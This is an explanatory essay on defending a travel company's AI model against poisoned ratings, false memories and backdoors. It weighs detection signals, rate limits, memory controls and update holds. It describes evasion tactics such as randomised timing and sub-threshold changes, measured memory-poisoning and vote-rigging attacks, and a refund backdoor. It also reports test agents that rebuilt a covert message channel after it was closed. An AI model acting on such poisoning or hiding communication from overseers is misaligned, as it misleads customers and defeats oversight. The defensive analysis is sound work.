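Some feedback changes an assistant's behaviour without passing through an update gate. If the travel company's program adjusts a table of provider scores after every rating, or saves a customer's correction as a memory, the feedback can affect the next answer. The gate may also have missed something and let a poisoned model reach customers. In both cases, the company depends on what it can detect and stop while the system is running.

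### Four signals in the feedback log

Zhang and colleagues suggest logging who sends feedback, how fast it arrives, which groups of users it comes from and how regular its timing is. The proposal comes from a position paper, and they report no detection or false-alarm rates for any of these signals. They also leave most of the baselines open. The travel company might fill in the details like this:

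| Signal | What the company logs | Baseline it needs | Innocent event that could trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor authority | The account, its age, how the user logged in, and whether they are staff or have a booking | Usual share of ratings from each kind of contributor | A promotion brings in thousands of new customers |
| Submission rate | The number of ratings per account, per provider and in total | Usual number for that provider and season | A travel agent rates 40 bookings after a group tour |
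| Shift between user groups | The rating, with the customer's region, language and internet address range | Each group's usual ratings | A storm closes one region's airport |
| Regular timing | The time of each rating, on the customer's device and on arrival | Usual variation in the gaps between ratings | An app uploads the day's ratings on the hour |

An account's authority works better for weighting its ratings than for triggering alarms. Ratings from new accounts can count for less until the accounts have some history, but a stolen account with five years of bookings will have high authority as soon as an attacker takes it over.

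The submission rate is the easiest signal to quantify. Suppose a hotel averages 20 ratings a week and customers rate independently. It will then get 35 or more by chance in about 0.15% of weeks. If the company lists 1,000 such hotels and sets the alarm at 35, it will get one or two false alarms a week, and probably more, because tour groups tend to rate together. An attacker who adds 400 ratings in one week will set off the alarm, but one who adds five a week will set it off only about once in 46 weeks, while supplying a fifth of the hotel's ratings.

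Zhang and colleagues' example of a shift between groups is a sudden 400% increase in five-star ratings from one region or address range. At a small hotel, that could mean five ratings instead of one, so the company needs a minimum count as well as a percentage. Address ranges can also be unreliable, since some phone companies route many customers through a few addresses.

Checking for regular timing catches only crude scripts. When people rate independently at a steady average rate, the standard deviation of the gaps between ratings is about the same as the average gap. If a script sends a rating every 60 seconds, the standard deviation is near zero, but an attacker can hide this regularity by choosing the delays at random.

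The log is more useful if it also links each rating to the answer being rated. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking whether less safe answers get higher ratings, and whether user satisfaction and policy violations rise together. These checks also need a baseline, because some correlation between unsafe answers and approval is normal even without an attacker. For example, users of Meta's chatbot rarely sent a heart after a justified refusal.

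### Measured results from vote rigging

The closest test results come from Chatbot Arena, a public site that shows users answers from two unnamed models and ranks models by their votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) used past votes and a simulated attacker, who could recognise the target model 95% of the time, to estimate how many votes it would take to change the ranking. Moving the second-ranked model to first place took 696 votes. Because the site picks models at random, the attacker had to submit about 45,000 prompts to cast that many.

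*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated two defences that look for unusual voters. The first suspended anyone who chose the same option 100 times in a row and discarded their next 200 votes. This cut the ranking gain by 80% for an attacker who abstained whenever the target model was absent. The second used a statistical test to find voters who differed from normal users. When one kind of attacker cast about 20% of their votes normally, detection accuracy fell to 20%, but the attacker lost less than 15% of the ranking gain.

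These simulations measured changes in a ranking, not in a trained model, but they suggest that detection can work well against an attacker who ignores it and poorly against one who adapts to it. Detection would probably be harder for the travel company, because a small hotel has few honest ratings for comparison.

### Rate limits and suspension of intake

A rate limit gives the company time to react. OWASP's *2. Input threats* recommends a limit for each user and a cap on total use, and describes the limits as a way to slow attacks rather than prevent them. In its example, an attack that needs 10,000 interactions takes about seven days at one a minute. With 100 accounts, the same attack would take 100 minutes.

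Limits on prompts hinder an attacker on Chatbot Arena more than limits on votes do, because each useful vote takes about 65 prompts. Prompt limits would protect the travel company less, since an attacker can ask directly about the hotel they are targeting.

A total cap on feedback can let an attacker shut out honest customers. If the company accepts only the first 3,000 ratings each day, an attacker can send 3,000 just after midnight and fill the quota. Picking 3,000 at random from the whole day's ratings avoids this, but the attacker's share of the ratings picked will still, on average, equal their share of all the ratings sent.

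Programs that learn from every rating need a limit on how fast their scores can move. Suppose each new rating moves a provider's score a tenth of the way towards that rating. Ten fake five-star ratings then raise a two-star provider to

5 − (5 − 2) × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 3.95 stars

A provider's score could rise by about two stars before anyone has read the alert. If the company limits changes to 0.1 stars a day, the same rise takes about 20 days. The limit also means that a provider that suddenly gets worse will keep its good score for longer.

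When an alarm goes off, the company can suspend intake, collecting ratings without letting them change scores or memories. It makes sense to start with one provider so that the rest of the service keeps learning. The company should also restore that provider's score from before the suspicious ratings, because otherwise the suspension will preserve the false score. An attacker might trigger an alarm on purpose to stop honest customers from correcting the score.

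OWASP supports throttling and suspending suspicious accounts, but warns that responding too aggressively can disrupt legitimate use. It gives no measurements of how well either control works against feedback poisoning.

### Checking outputs and limiting actions

Output checks and action limits can reduce harm even when nobody knows what caused the bad behaviour. For instance, before the assistant sends a reply about refunds, ordinary software can compare the stated terms with the booking system and block the reply if they don't match. This check works equally well whether the error came from a fake rating, a false memory or the model's parameters. However, it only works for claims the company can check against a reliable record, which excludes most recommendations.

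OWASP advises enforcing the assistant's permissions in software outside the model, because an attacker may be able to persuade a model to ignore rules that exist only in its instructions. It also recommends cumulative limits. If the assistant may refund up to €100 without approval, an attacker who makes 500 successful requests can get €50,000. A limit of €2,000 a day across the whole service restricts the daily loss to that amount until staff can investigate, though it will delay some honest refunds on busy days.

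OWASP also includes a rule that an agent session without human supervision should combine at most two of three abilities: processing untrusted input, reaching sensitive data or systems, and changing something or communicating externally. An assistant that reads customers' emails, opens their booking records and issues refunds has all three, so a person should supervise it. The company could let the assistant prepare a refund and have an employee release the payment in the payment system, where the employee sees the actual amount and recipient instead of the assistant's summary.

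OWASP acknowledges that people who approve hundreds of ordinary requests may stop reading them. Permissions also can't prevent harm done through actions the company has allowed. The assistant is allowed to recommend providers, so poisoning can make it favour an overpriced one without breaking any limit. OWASP reports no measurements of how much these controls reduce the harm from poisoning.

### Write permissions and source labels for memory

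Documents and memories need separate treatment because a single false entry can affect many later answers. OWASP's *4. Runtime conventional security threats* uses the term "augmentation data" for anything a system adds to the model's input, such as retrieved documents, memories and system prompts. In its example, someone sends a customer support system a request containing an invented return policy. One agent saves a summary in the agents' shared store, and the others repeat the policy to customers until somebody finds and removes the entry.

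OWASP's integrity control for stored memories treats them as untrusted input. The operator restricts which agents and sessions can read or write each part of the store, records where every entry came from, and checks entries before they reach the model. OWASP says that distinguishing legitimate updates from poisoning remains difficult at scale, so it relies on the access limits to contain any poisoned entries the checks miss. It doesn't report any tests of the control.

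Strict write permissions would have prevented the false return policy from spreading. The travel company could let the assistant write to the current customer's memory but allow only named staff to change shared policies. It would still have to protect customers' memories, because the assistant is authorised to save a note summarising an email even when a stranger wrote the email.

Dash and colleagues attacked two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, to measure how much the rules for saving and retrieving memories might matter. Both agents ran on the same language model. Hermes saves more freely than OpenClaw and loads its memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when it decides to.

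| Result | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that put the false content into memory | 34.25% | 66.67% |
| Stored attacks that affected a later session | 17.40% | 64.70% |
| False facts that entered memory | 8.33% | 64.50% |
| Stored false facts that affected a later session | 5.93% | 42.12% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives an overall success rate for false facts of about 0.5% of attempts on OpenClaw and 27% on Hermes. The agents also differ in other ways, so their memory rules may not explain the whole gap. To measure the effect of its own rule, a company would have to change only that rule and repeat the attacks.

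Source labels help only if later processing preserves them. Agents often summarise long conversations, and a summary can put a claim from an email beside something the customer said. The company could give the summary the trust level of its least trusted source, or keep the two claims apart. Dash and colleagues recommend recording the source of every write and isolating untrusted content during summarisation, but they didn't test either measure.

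### Separation, expiry and deletion

Keeping each customer's memories separate keeps a false note from affecting other customers, but agents can also pass information through caches and shared tools. OWASP cites OpenAI's August 2026 account of test agents that used an internal software package service as a shared message board. The agents restored this channel after OpenAI tried to close it. A company therefore has to check every service that keeps data between sessions, including those not usually thought of as memory.

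Expiry dates limit how long an undetected false entry can do harm. OWASP recommends reviewing an agent's working context between tasks and resetting it where appropriate, but its control sets no expiry date for long-term memories. The travel company could delete unconfirmed claims from emails after a week and keep a customer's own wheelchair requirement until they change it. An attacker could send the false claim again each week, though this would create more evidence of the attack. None of the studies discussed here measured the benefit of such a rule.

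Deletion also has to cover search indexes and cached answers. Zhang and colleagues propose measuring how long an outdated entry stays in memory after a correction. OWASP wants a permanent log of memory changes, so that investigators can reconstruct what was in memory at any point. That log will contain the poisoned text, so the company must keep the log where the assistant can't retrieve it.

### Tested defences against memory poisoning

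Memory poisoning works well against undefended agents in experiments. *MemPoison* (2026) found that, across ten agents, poisoned memories shifted answers towards the attacker's target 55% to 67% of the time. The same agents completed 91% to 97% of tasks correctly without poison, so ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the weakness. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cautions that an earlier attack achieved its high success rates under largely idealised or controlled conditions.

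*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested an attack and a defence on personal assistants that handle email and calendars. The attacker could only send messages. One message said a colleague's email address had changed, so that the assistant would later send confidential mail to the attacker. The researchers ran 16 such scenarios on five agent designs with four language models. Without a defence, the agents stored about 98% of the attacks, and the average activation rate was about 60%.

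Their defence, AM-Sentry, asks a language model to score each memory before storage, then applies fixed rules to the scores. One version calculates a memory's vulnerability as

*V* = *t*(1 − *o*)

where *t* depends on the type of content and *o* on how trustworthy its origin is. It rejects a memory if *V* is 0.6 or more. Contact information has *t* = 0.1 and an untrusted email has *o* = 0.2, so a false change of address scores only 0.08. A new work procedure from the same email (*t* = 0.7) scores 0.56 and also passes. There is a separate test of usefulness, but a memory that the model rates as essential passes it even with no trust at all. With GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this version still admitted at least 70% of the attacks.

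The strictest version of the defence has a model score each memory on seven properties. One is the risk that the memory will redirect messages, leak information or enable unauthorised actions, and the defence rejects any memory where this looks likely. It combines the other six scores into a total, and a second model checks for signs that the message has manipulated the first. A memory from an untrusted source can still score 0.7 if everything else about it looks harmless, well above the minimum of 0.4, so the defence depends heavily on the first model recognising the danger.

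AM-Sentry can also screen memories again when the agent retrieves them. It drops those that are irrelevant, contradict trusted information or contain instructions from an untrusted source. These are the results for attacks worded as polite requests or false facts, which were the hardest to detect:

| Defence | Three larger models | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest storage rules: attacks stored | 15% on average | 77% |
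| Storage rules and retrieval screen: attacks that changed behaviour | Under 12% on average | 20% |

The defences reduced usefulness only slightly. For the one agent design that Torres and colleagues discuss in detail, the strictest rules or the retrieval screen typically lowered the match between the agent's answers and reference answers by 0.01 to 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attackers didn't know about the defence, however, and the researchers chose the weights in the formulas by intuition. The figures are good evidence that storage rules and retrieval checks help, but they may overstate the protection against someone who writes messages to get past those defences.

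Filters designed for prompt injection do less well, because a false memory doesn't have to contain a command. In tests by Dash and colleagues, the best filter, PromptArmor, caught 67.67% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84.44% of attacks with obvious patterns but only 42.50% of those that looked like ordinary information. Adapting it to memory poisoning didn't help. When Torres and colleagues ran PromptArmor on their own attacks, it caught 85% of direct commands but only 6% of the more politely worded messages.

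Checking entries one at a time may also miss an attack that uses several. Some of the attacks in *MemPoison* split the poison across records that each looked plausible. These attacks often needed the agent to retrieve several of the records together, which makes them harder to carry out.

Other defences rely on a store's clean entries to outweigh the poisoned ones. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes RobustRAG, which uses voting to reduce the influence of contaminated documents. One bad document among ten should be outvoted, but voting fails if an attacker supplies all ten. *SMSR* (2026) presents a defence with a mathematical guarantee and notes that existing legitimate memories dilute an attack. Dilution would protect new customers least, because their memories are nearly empty.

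### After a bad change has reached customers

If a poisoned model is already live, the company should first suspend feedback intake, because customers are rating the poisoned model's answers. It can then pass the affected questions to staff and withdraw risky permissions. OWASP advises doing this in the surrounding infrastructure, so that it works even if the agent doesn't follow instructions. It also advises preserving logs and memory before anyone cleans them. Returning to an earlier model restores the parameters but not the memory store, so the restored model may read the same false notes.

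Runtime controls can limit the damage from a backdoor, but they can't remove it. Suppose fake ratings have taught a company's assistant to approve any refund when a message contains a certain phrase. A refund limit caps the loss, and a filter can block the phrase once staff know it. Neither control changes the parameters that link the phrase to the refund, so an attacker who finds a wording that the filter misses can trigger the same behaviour until the company retrains or replaces the model.

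A backdoor may leave no trace in live traffic until someone uses its trigger phrase. Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who places a poisoned model in a company's model store, with a backdoor that activates only under specific conditions. Checking the model's signature or checksum would expose the swapped file. If the company's own training produced the backdoor, they suggest looking for unusual changes in the parameters after an update, but they give no detection rate.

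Monitoring can also miss a backdoor after an attacker starts to use it. If staff review 1% of conversations at random and the phrase appears in ten conversations, they have about a 10% chance of reading even one, and they then have to notice that the refund was wrong.

A long period without incidents offers limited reassurance. If the company could recognise every failure and found none in 3 million conversations, it could be 95% confident that failures affect fewer than about one in a million conversations of the same kind. That estimate doesn't cover failures triggered by a phrase that only the attacker knows and hasn't yet used.

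## Whether feedback defences belong at training time or at runtime

The sources discussed here differ in how much they emphasise checking feedback before training versus protecting the running system, and some cover only part of the problem. None recommends doing one and ignoring the other.

The NSA and its partners place feedback defences at training time. They want user feedback verified each time it enters a model, and they hold the people who train and fine-tune models responsible for dealing with poisoning. They also recommend monitoring a system's inputs and outputs at runtime.

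Batzolis and colleagues write that compromises in the model layer are "seldom remediable by deployment-time controls alone". They mean poisoned preference data, backdoored reward models and models without a verifiable signature. This is a judgement rather than a measured result, and it applies to a customer's rating only once somebody has trained a model on it.

Zhang and colleagues argue for runtime monitoring because operators should expect failures after deployment. They exclude training-stage attacks, so they don't compare monitoring with cleaning the training data. They respond to three alternatives: red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses; guardrails, which filter inputs and outputs or block forbidden actions; and alignment, which trains the model to behave safely. They regard all three as useful but insufficient, and don't include update gates among the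 alternatives.

Their objections apply only partly to a gate. They say red teaming is episodic and covers only attacks the testers imagined. A gate runs at every update, although its test questions also cover only imagined attacks. They say guardrails check individual messages or action sequences and miss wider patterns, but a gate that reviews a week's ratings together can detect a campaign quite well. Their reply to alignment, that no model is perfect, applies fully to gates, so the company needs a way to notice what got through.

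Some of the monitoring they propose would work as an update gate if operators did it before releasing a model update and could refuse the update. They want operators to record who submitted each update, verify its signature and check that the training job followed approved policies.

OWASP covers both training time and runtime. It classifies fake reviews as development-time poisoning, but also asks operators to protect the data that a running system collects if the model keeps learning from it. That seems right, though it doesn't settle how much a company should rely on defences at each stage.

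### How much of the disagreement is about words

A filter that checks ratings six months after release is a training-time control if "training time" means any change to the model's parameters, but a runtime control if the term means only the period before release. Several sources have headings that suggest one classification and advice that suggests the other.

The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Machine learning principles* covers continual learning, in which a model keeps training after deployment, in its part on secure operation. But it refers readers back to the development-stage rules for gathering data and advises treating a retrained model as a new one. Joint guidelines on the Australian Cyber Security Centre's website (2023) cover both stages by defining data poisoning as the corruption of training data or user feedback. *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a paper on attacks against reasoning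 models, separates train-time from test-time poisoning by whether the attack changes the model's weights.

The dispute over ratings is largely about terminology. If a rating will go into the next update, all these definitions lead to the same control, which is to check the rating before training on it.

The definitions do differ on memory. For the NCSC, continual learning includes any case where data collected in operation affects the model's behaviour, which would cover a note that an assistant saves and later reads. The definition in *Thought-Transfer* places the same note at test time, because no weights change. A company that followed the NCSC would check the note as it checks training data.

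Whether a feedback defence is labelled training-time or runtime, a practical choice remains between catching poisoned feedback before it changes the system and detecting and undoing the change afterwards.

### What lasts, and when the attack shows

Poison tends to persist once it reaches a model's parameters, which favours checking feedback before training on it. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) collects studies in which poisoned behaviour survived further training, sometimes because the attacker had designed it to. The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* also used votes on passing outputs to make lasting changes to the model.

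But even if a change is permanent in one version of a model, the service can return to an earlier version. A company that kept last week's parameters can restore them in about a day. The warning from Batzolis and colleagues applies to a compromise deep in a model's history, where no clean version exists or going back would lose months of work. A poisoned update caught the next day is a much smaller problem, but it grows with each nightly update, because a rollback would also discard what the model has since learned from legitimate feedback.

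OWASP describes a repair called selective amnesia, which doesn't need a clean earlier version of the model. The developer first fine-tunes the poisoned model on clean data with random labels, so that it loses both the backdoor and the ability to do its normal task, then restores that ability with a small, correctly labelled set. According to OWASP, this takes clean data equal to about 0.1% of the original training set, and on the MNIST handwritten digits it ran about 30 times faster than training from scratch. A digit classifier is easy to retrain, however. Removing and then restoring a language model's ability to answer customers would be far riskier, and OWASP gives no figures for that.

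Neither training-time nor runtime defences are clearly better placed to detect an attack. A rating campaign is easiest to trace in the feedback log, where the company can see the accounts, times and targets before any training. If the ratings look ordinary, the changed answers may be the only evidence, and those appear only after an update. OpenAI's sycophantic model of April 2025 was such a case, because the ratings behind it were apparently sincere. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the episode, testers were told to focus on tone and style, with no explicit mention of sycophancy. The problem affected conversations of every sort, and live use exposed it within days, but a change to the answers about one provider could go unnoticed for much longer.

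### One rating campaign in a model with nightly updates

Suppose the travel company trains its assistant every night on that day's ratings. From the start of Monday, an attacker's accounts give five stars whenever the assistant recommends one overpriced airport transfer firm. The assistant recommends transfers to 1,000 customers a day, and each night of training on the poisoned ratings makes it recommend this firm to another 10% of them. It therefore recommends the firm wrongly to 100 customers on Tuesday and 200 on Wednesday. Staff need three days of evidence to recognise the campaign, so they recognise it early on Thursday, just after the third poisoned update.

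If the company holds every rating for *h* days before training on it, and staff recognise the campaign after *D* days, the number of poisoned updates is

*n* = *D* − *h*, or zero if *h* is at least *D*

The number of customers who get the bad recommendation before staff recognise the campaign is then 100 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2. With no hold, *n* is 3, so the number is 300.

**With runtime controls only**, the company can't prevent those 300 recommendations. An output check wouldn't stop them, because the firm exists, its prices are accurate and the assistant has permission to recommend it. But on Thursday morning the company can suspend the intake of ratings and replace the assistant's choice of transfer with a fixed list of vetted firms, which ends the harm at once. It then restores Sunday's model, which takes a day, and loses what the model learned from three nights of honest ratings until it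 has cleaned the ratings and trained again.

**With an update gate only**, the result depends on whether the gate holds ratings back. A gate that only checks each batch overnight lets all three batches through, because nobody can tell yet that the ratings are false. (It would do better if its protected tests covered this firm.) On Thursday the gate can block the next update, but it can't change what the live model recommends, so another 300 customers get the bad recommendation while the company restores the old version. With a three-day hold, Monday's ratings aren't due for training until Thursday night. Staff delete them on Thursday morning, so no customer ever uses a poisoned model.

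The table also shows a quieter campaign that staff take five days to recognise, on the assumption that each night's poison is just as effective and that restoring a model always takes a day.

| Defence | Bad recommendations, 3 days to recognise | Bad recommendations, 5 days to recognise | Extra wait for honest corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime controls only | 300 | 1,000 | None |
| Overnight gate only | 600 | 1,500 | None |
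| Gate with three-day hold only | 0 | 300 | 3 days |
| One-day hold and runtime controls | 100 | 600 | 1 day |
| Three-day hold and runtime controls | 0 | 100 | 3 days |

The amounts are invented, but the pattern comes from the timing. A hold stops a campaign completely only if it lasts at least as long as it takes to recognise the campaign, and an attacker who learns the hold's length can slow down. Even then, the hold reduces the number of poisoned updates, which runtime controls can't do, but runtime controls are needed to stop the harm on the day staff discover it.

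The last column can outweigh the others. Suppose a genuine transfer firm moves its pickup point on Monday, customers correct the assistant that day, and 200 people a day ask where to go. The model would give the right answer on Tuesday without a hold, but a three-day hold would delay that until Friday and add 600 wrong answers. In a week without an attack, the hold would do only harm. Staff can avoid most of that harm by correcting the help page that the assistant reads, but only if they notice the move.

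A compromise is to hold only the ratings marked as unusual in the runtime log and train on the rest the same night, so that most corrections still arrive on time. This works only against campaigns whose accounts look unusual on the first day, so it misses any that staff need three days of evidence to recognise.

Using both kinds of control helps most when they fail for different reasons. If the gate and the monitoring each miss one campaign in five, independently, then one in 25 gets past both. But if both rely mainly on account age, an attacker with old accounts gets past both, and the second control adds very little.

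Batzolis and colleagues describe an intruder who takes over the automated pipeline that builds and releases models. The intruder could insert a poisoned model, alter the records so that the model appears to have passed its tests, disable the guardrails and suppress the alerts. Someone who can only submit ratings has no such access, but if a company runs its gate and its monitoring from the same pipeline, an intruder with one stolen password could disable both.

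### The same week with a false memory

Now suppose the attacker uses no ratings. On Monday morning, a message leads the assistant to save a note in its shared memory that the overpriced firm is the company's preferred partner. The note takes effect without any training, so the assistant may use it in the next conversation.

If the note sends 100 customers a day to the firm, 300 will have received the recommendation by Thursday, when staff find the note and delete it along with any cached copies. The company doesn't have to restore a model or lose what it learned from honest feedback. A gate that covers only parameter updates would miss the note because it doesn't check notes. Without runtime monitoring, the note would stay until a customer complained.

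A check when the assistant writes to memory does help. If every shared note has to wait for a named employee's approval, and the employee checks it against the list of partners, a false one reaches nobody. This control operates entirely at runtime, but like an update gate, it comes before the change. It also has the same drawback, since honest notes have to wait.

*Thought-Transfer* argues that test-time attacks have limited practical use because the attacker must intervene while the system is running. Memory weakens that argument, because here the attacker intervenes only once, on Monday, and the assistant keeps using the note.

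The company needs both kinds of control if it also trains on its conversations. By Thursday, three nights of training may have included answers based on the false note, and deleting the note does not undo that training. If the company recorded which memory entries the assistant used for each answer, it can remove the affected conversations before it trains again.

### When a supplier owns the model

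So far the travel company has controlled how its model is trained. Many companies instead send customers' questions to a supplier's hosted model, which they can't inspect or retrain.

This rules out many of the defences that researchers have studied. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that defences during training, and repairs after it, require white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals. Filtering the data beforehand requires the training set. A customer of a hosted model normally has neither. OWASP also notes that whoever obtains a model cannot protect its parameters against tampering at the supplier.

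| Control | The company trains its own model | The company runs a copy of a supplier's model | The supplier hosts the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter feedback before training | Company | Company for its own fine-tuning, supplier for anything earlier | Supplier; the company can screen only the ratings it passes on |
| Test a new version before using it | Company | Company | Supplier; also the company, if it can stay on the old version meanwhile |
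| Repair or restore the parameters | Company | Company, though it may lack a clean original | Supplier |
| Check answers, limit actions and suspend features | Company | Company | Company |

The bottom row is the only one where the company always has control. For a customer of a hosted model, this is a better reason to invest in runtime controls than any argument about which stage matters more.

The customer in the second row has more power than it may seem to have. If the supplier lets customers stay on a fixed version, the travel company can run its own protected questions on each new version and switch only when it is satisfied. This gives the company an update gate even though it can't update the model itself. The gate fails if the supplier changes the model without notice, and OWASP lists such silent updates among the risks customers need to manage.

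Runtime monitoring is also harder when a supplier hosts the model. Zhang and colleagues say that an outsider who sees only inputs and outputs can't keep a rigorous audit log, and they ask cloud providers to give customers more signals about what happens inside. The travel company might see that its assistant has started to favour one transfer firm, but it couldn't tell whether the cause was poisoned feedback, a new system prompt or an ordinary update.

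The NSA and its partners want suppliers of general-purpose models to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data, and customers to review these claims before accepting a model. Because the certification covers only known compromised data, a supplier can honestly give it for a model with a backdoor that nobody has found.

Batzolis and colleagues read the EU AI Act as passing the main accountability from supplier to deployer when the system goes into use. The deployer becomes responsible for human oversight, logging and telling users that they are dealing with AI, while the supplier must still monitor the system after release and cooperate over incidents. Batzolis and colleagues point out that the deployer usually can't see the earlier choices that all this depends on. Since most of these duties concern high-risk systems, the travel company would rely mainly on its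 contract. The contract could cover whether the supplier trains on customers' ratings, how much notice it gives of an update, how long old versions stay available and how quickly it reports a poisoning incident.

The travel company knows which accounts are new, which customers completed a booking and which rated 50 providers in an hour. The supplier decides whether to train on the feedback, but may receive only a question, an answer and a star rating. The company therefore has to screen ratings before passing them on, or send the supplier enough account information to screen them, which raises privacy problems. If the supplier pools ratings from many businesses, screening by one of them won't stop false ratings that arrive through another.

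Each side also has information that the other lacks. Only the supplier can compare the model's parameters before and after an update, and only the travel company knows its refund terms and which transfer firms it trusts. So it would make little sense for the supplier to promise correct recommendations, or for the company to promise an unpoisoned model.

### When a new version arrives every few hours

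A three-day hold on feedback is tolerable when a model is updated nightly, but not when it is updated every five hours. Jackson and colleagues report that pace for the coding model Composer, whose users usually respond to a suggested edit within an hour. With five-hour updates, a campaign that takes three days to recognise can affect 14 versions, but holding feedback for three days would deprive the training method of the fresh feedback it relies on.

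In 2022 the NCSC warned that continual learning requires a new security assessment for every version, possibly several times a day, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance* reported. The agency's *Machine learning principles* is more flexible. Operators may decide how often people test updates by hand, based on the application and the risk they accept, and an automatic alert can trigger human review when a new version differs greatly from earlier ones.

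Automatic checks can keep up with a five-hour cycle, but they can't supply the three days of evidence that staff needed in the transfer example. A patient attacker can also keep each change below the alert's threshold. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* about wireless systems that keep learning after deployment. Continued learning gives people more time to influence a system, and many updates together can move it away from the conditions it was designed for.

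In the extreme case, a model updates after every rating, so receiving a rating and training on it are almost the same event. A check on the incoming rating is then both a runtime control and a training-time control. The company can still choose between checking ratings first and repairing the model later, but with only seconds to decide, it has to rely much more on limiting and undoing changes.

Developers can limit the damage from poisoned feedback by reducing the number of people a change to the model can reach. The NCSC notes that training on a user's own device affects only that copy of the model, provided nobody merges the result into a central one. An attacker would then mostly poison their own assistant, but honest customers would no longer benefit from one another's corrections.

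Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work, which would fall somewhere in between. Poison in one organisation's version might stay there, but there would be less honest feedback to dilute it. One dishonest programmer among 50 would supply about 2% of that version's feedback, compared with a negligible share of the feedback from all users.

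The travel company could also train at two speeds. It could put each night's learning into an adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to a model that otherwise stays fixed, and train the main model only on ratings at least a week old. Customers' corrections would still take effect the next day. On Thursday morning, the company could discard the adapters trained since Monday and go back to Sunday's. The main model would need no repair because none of the false ratings would have reached it.
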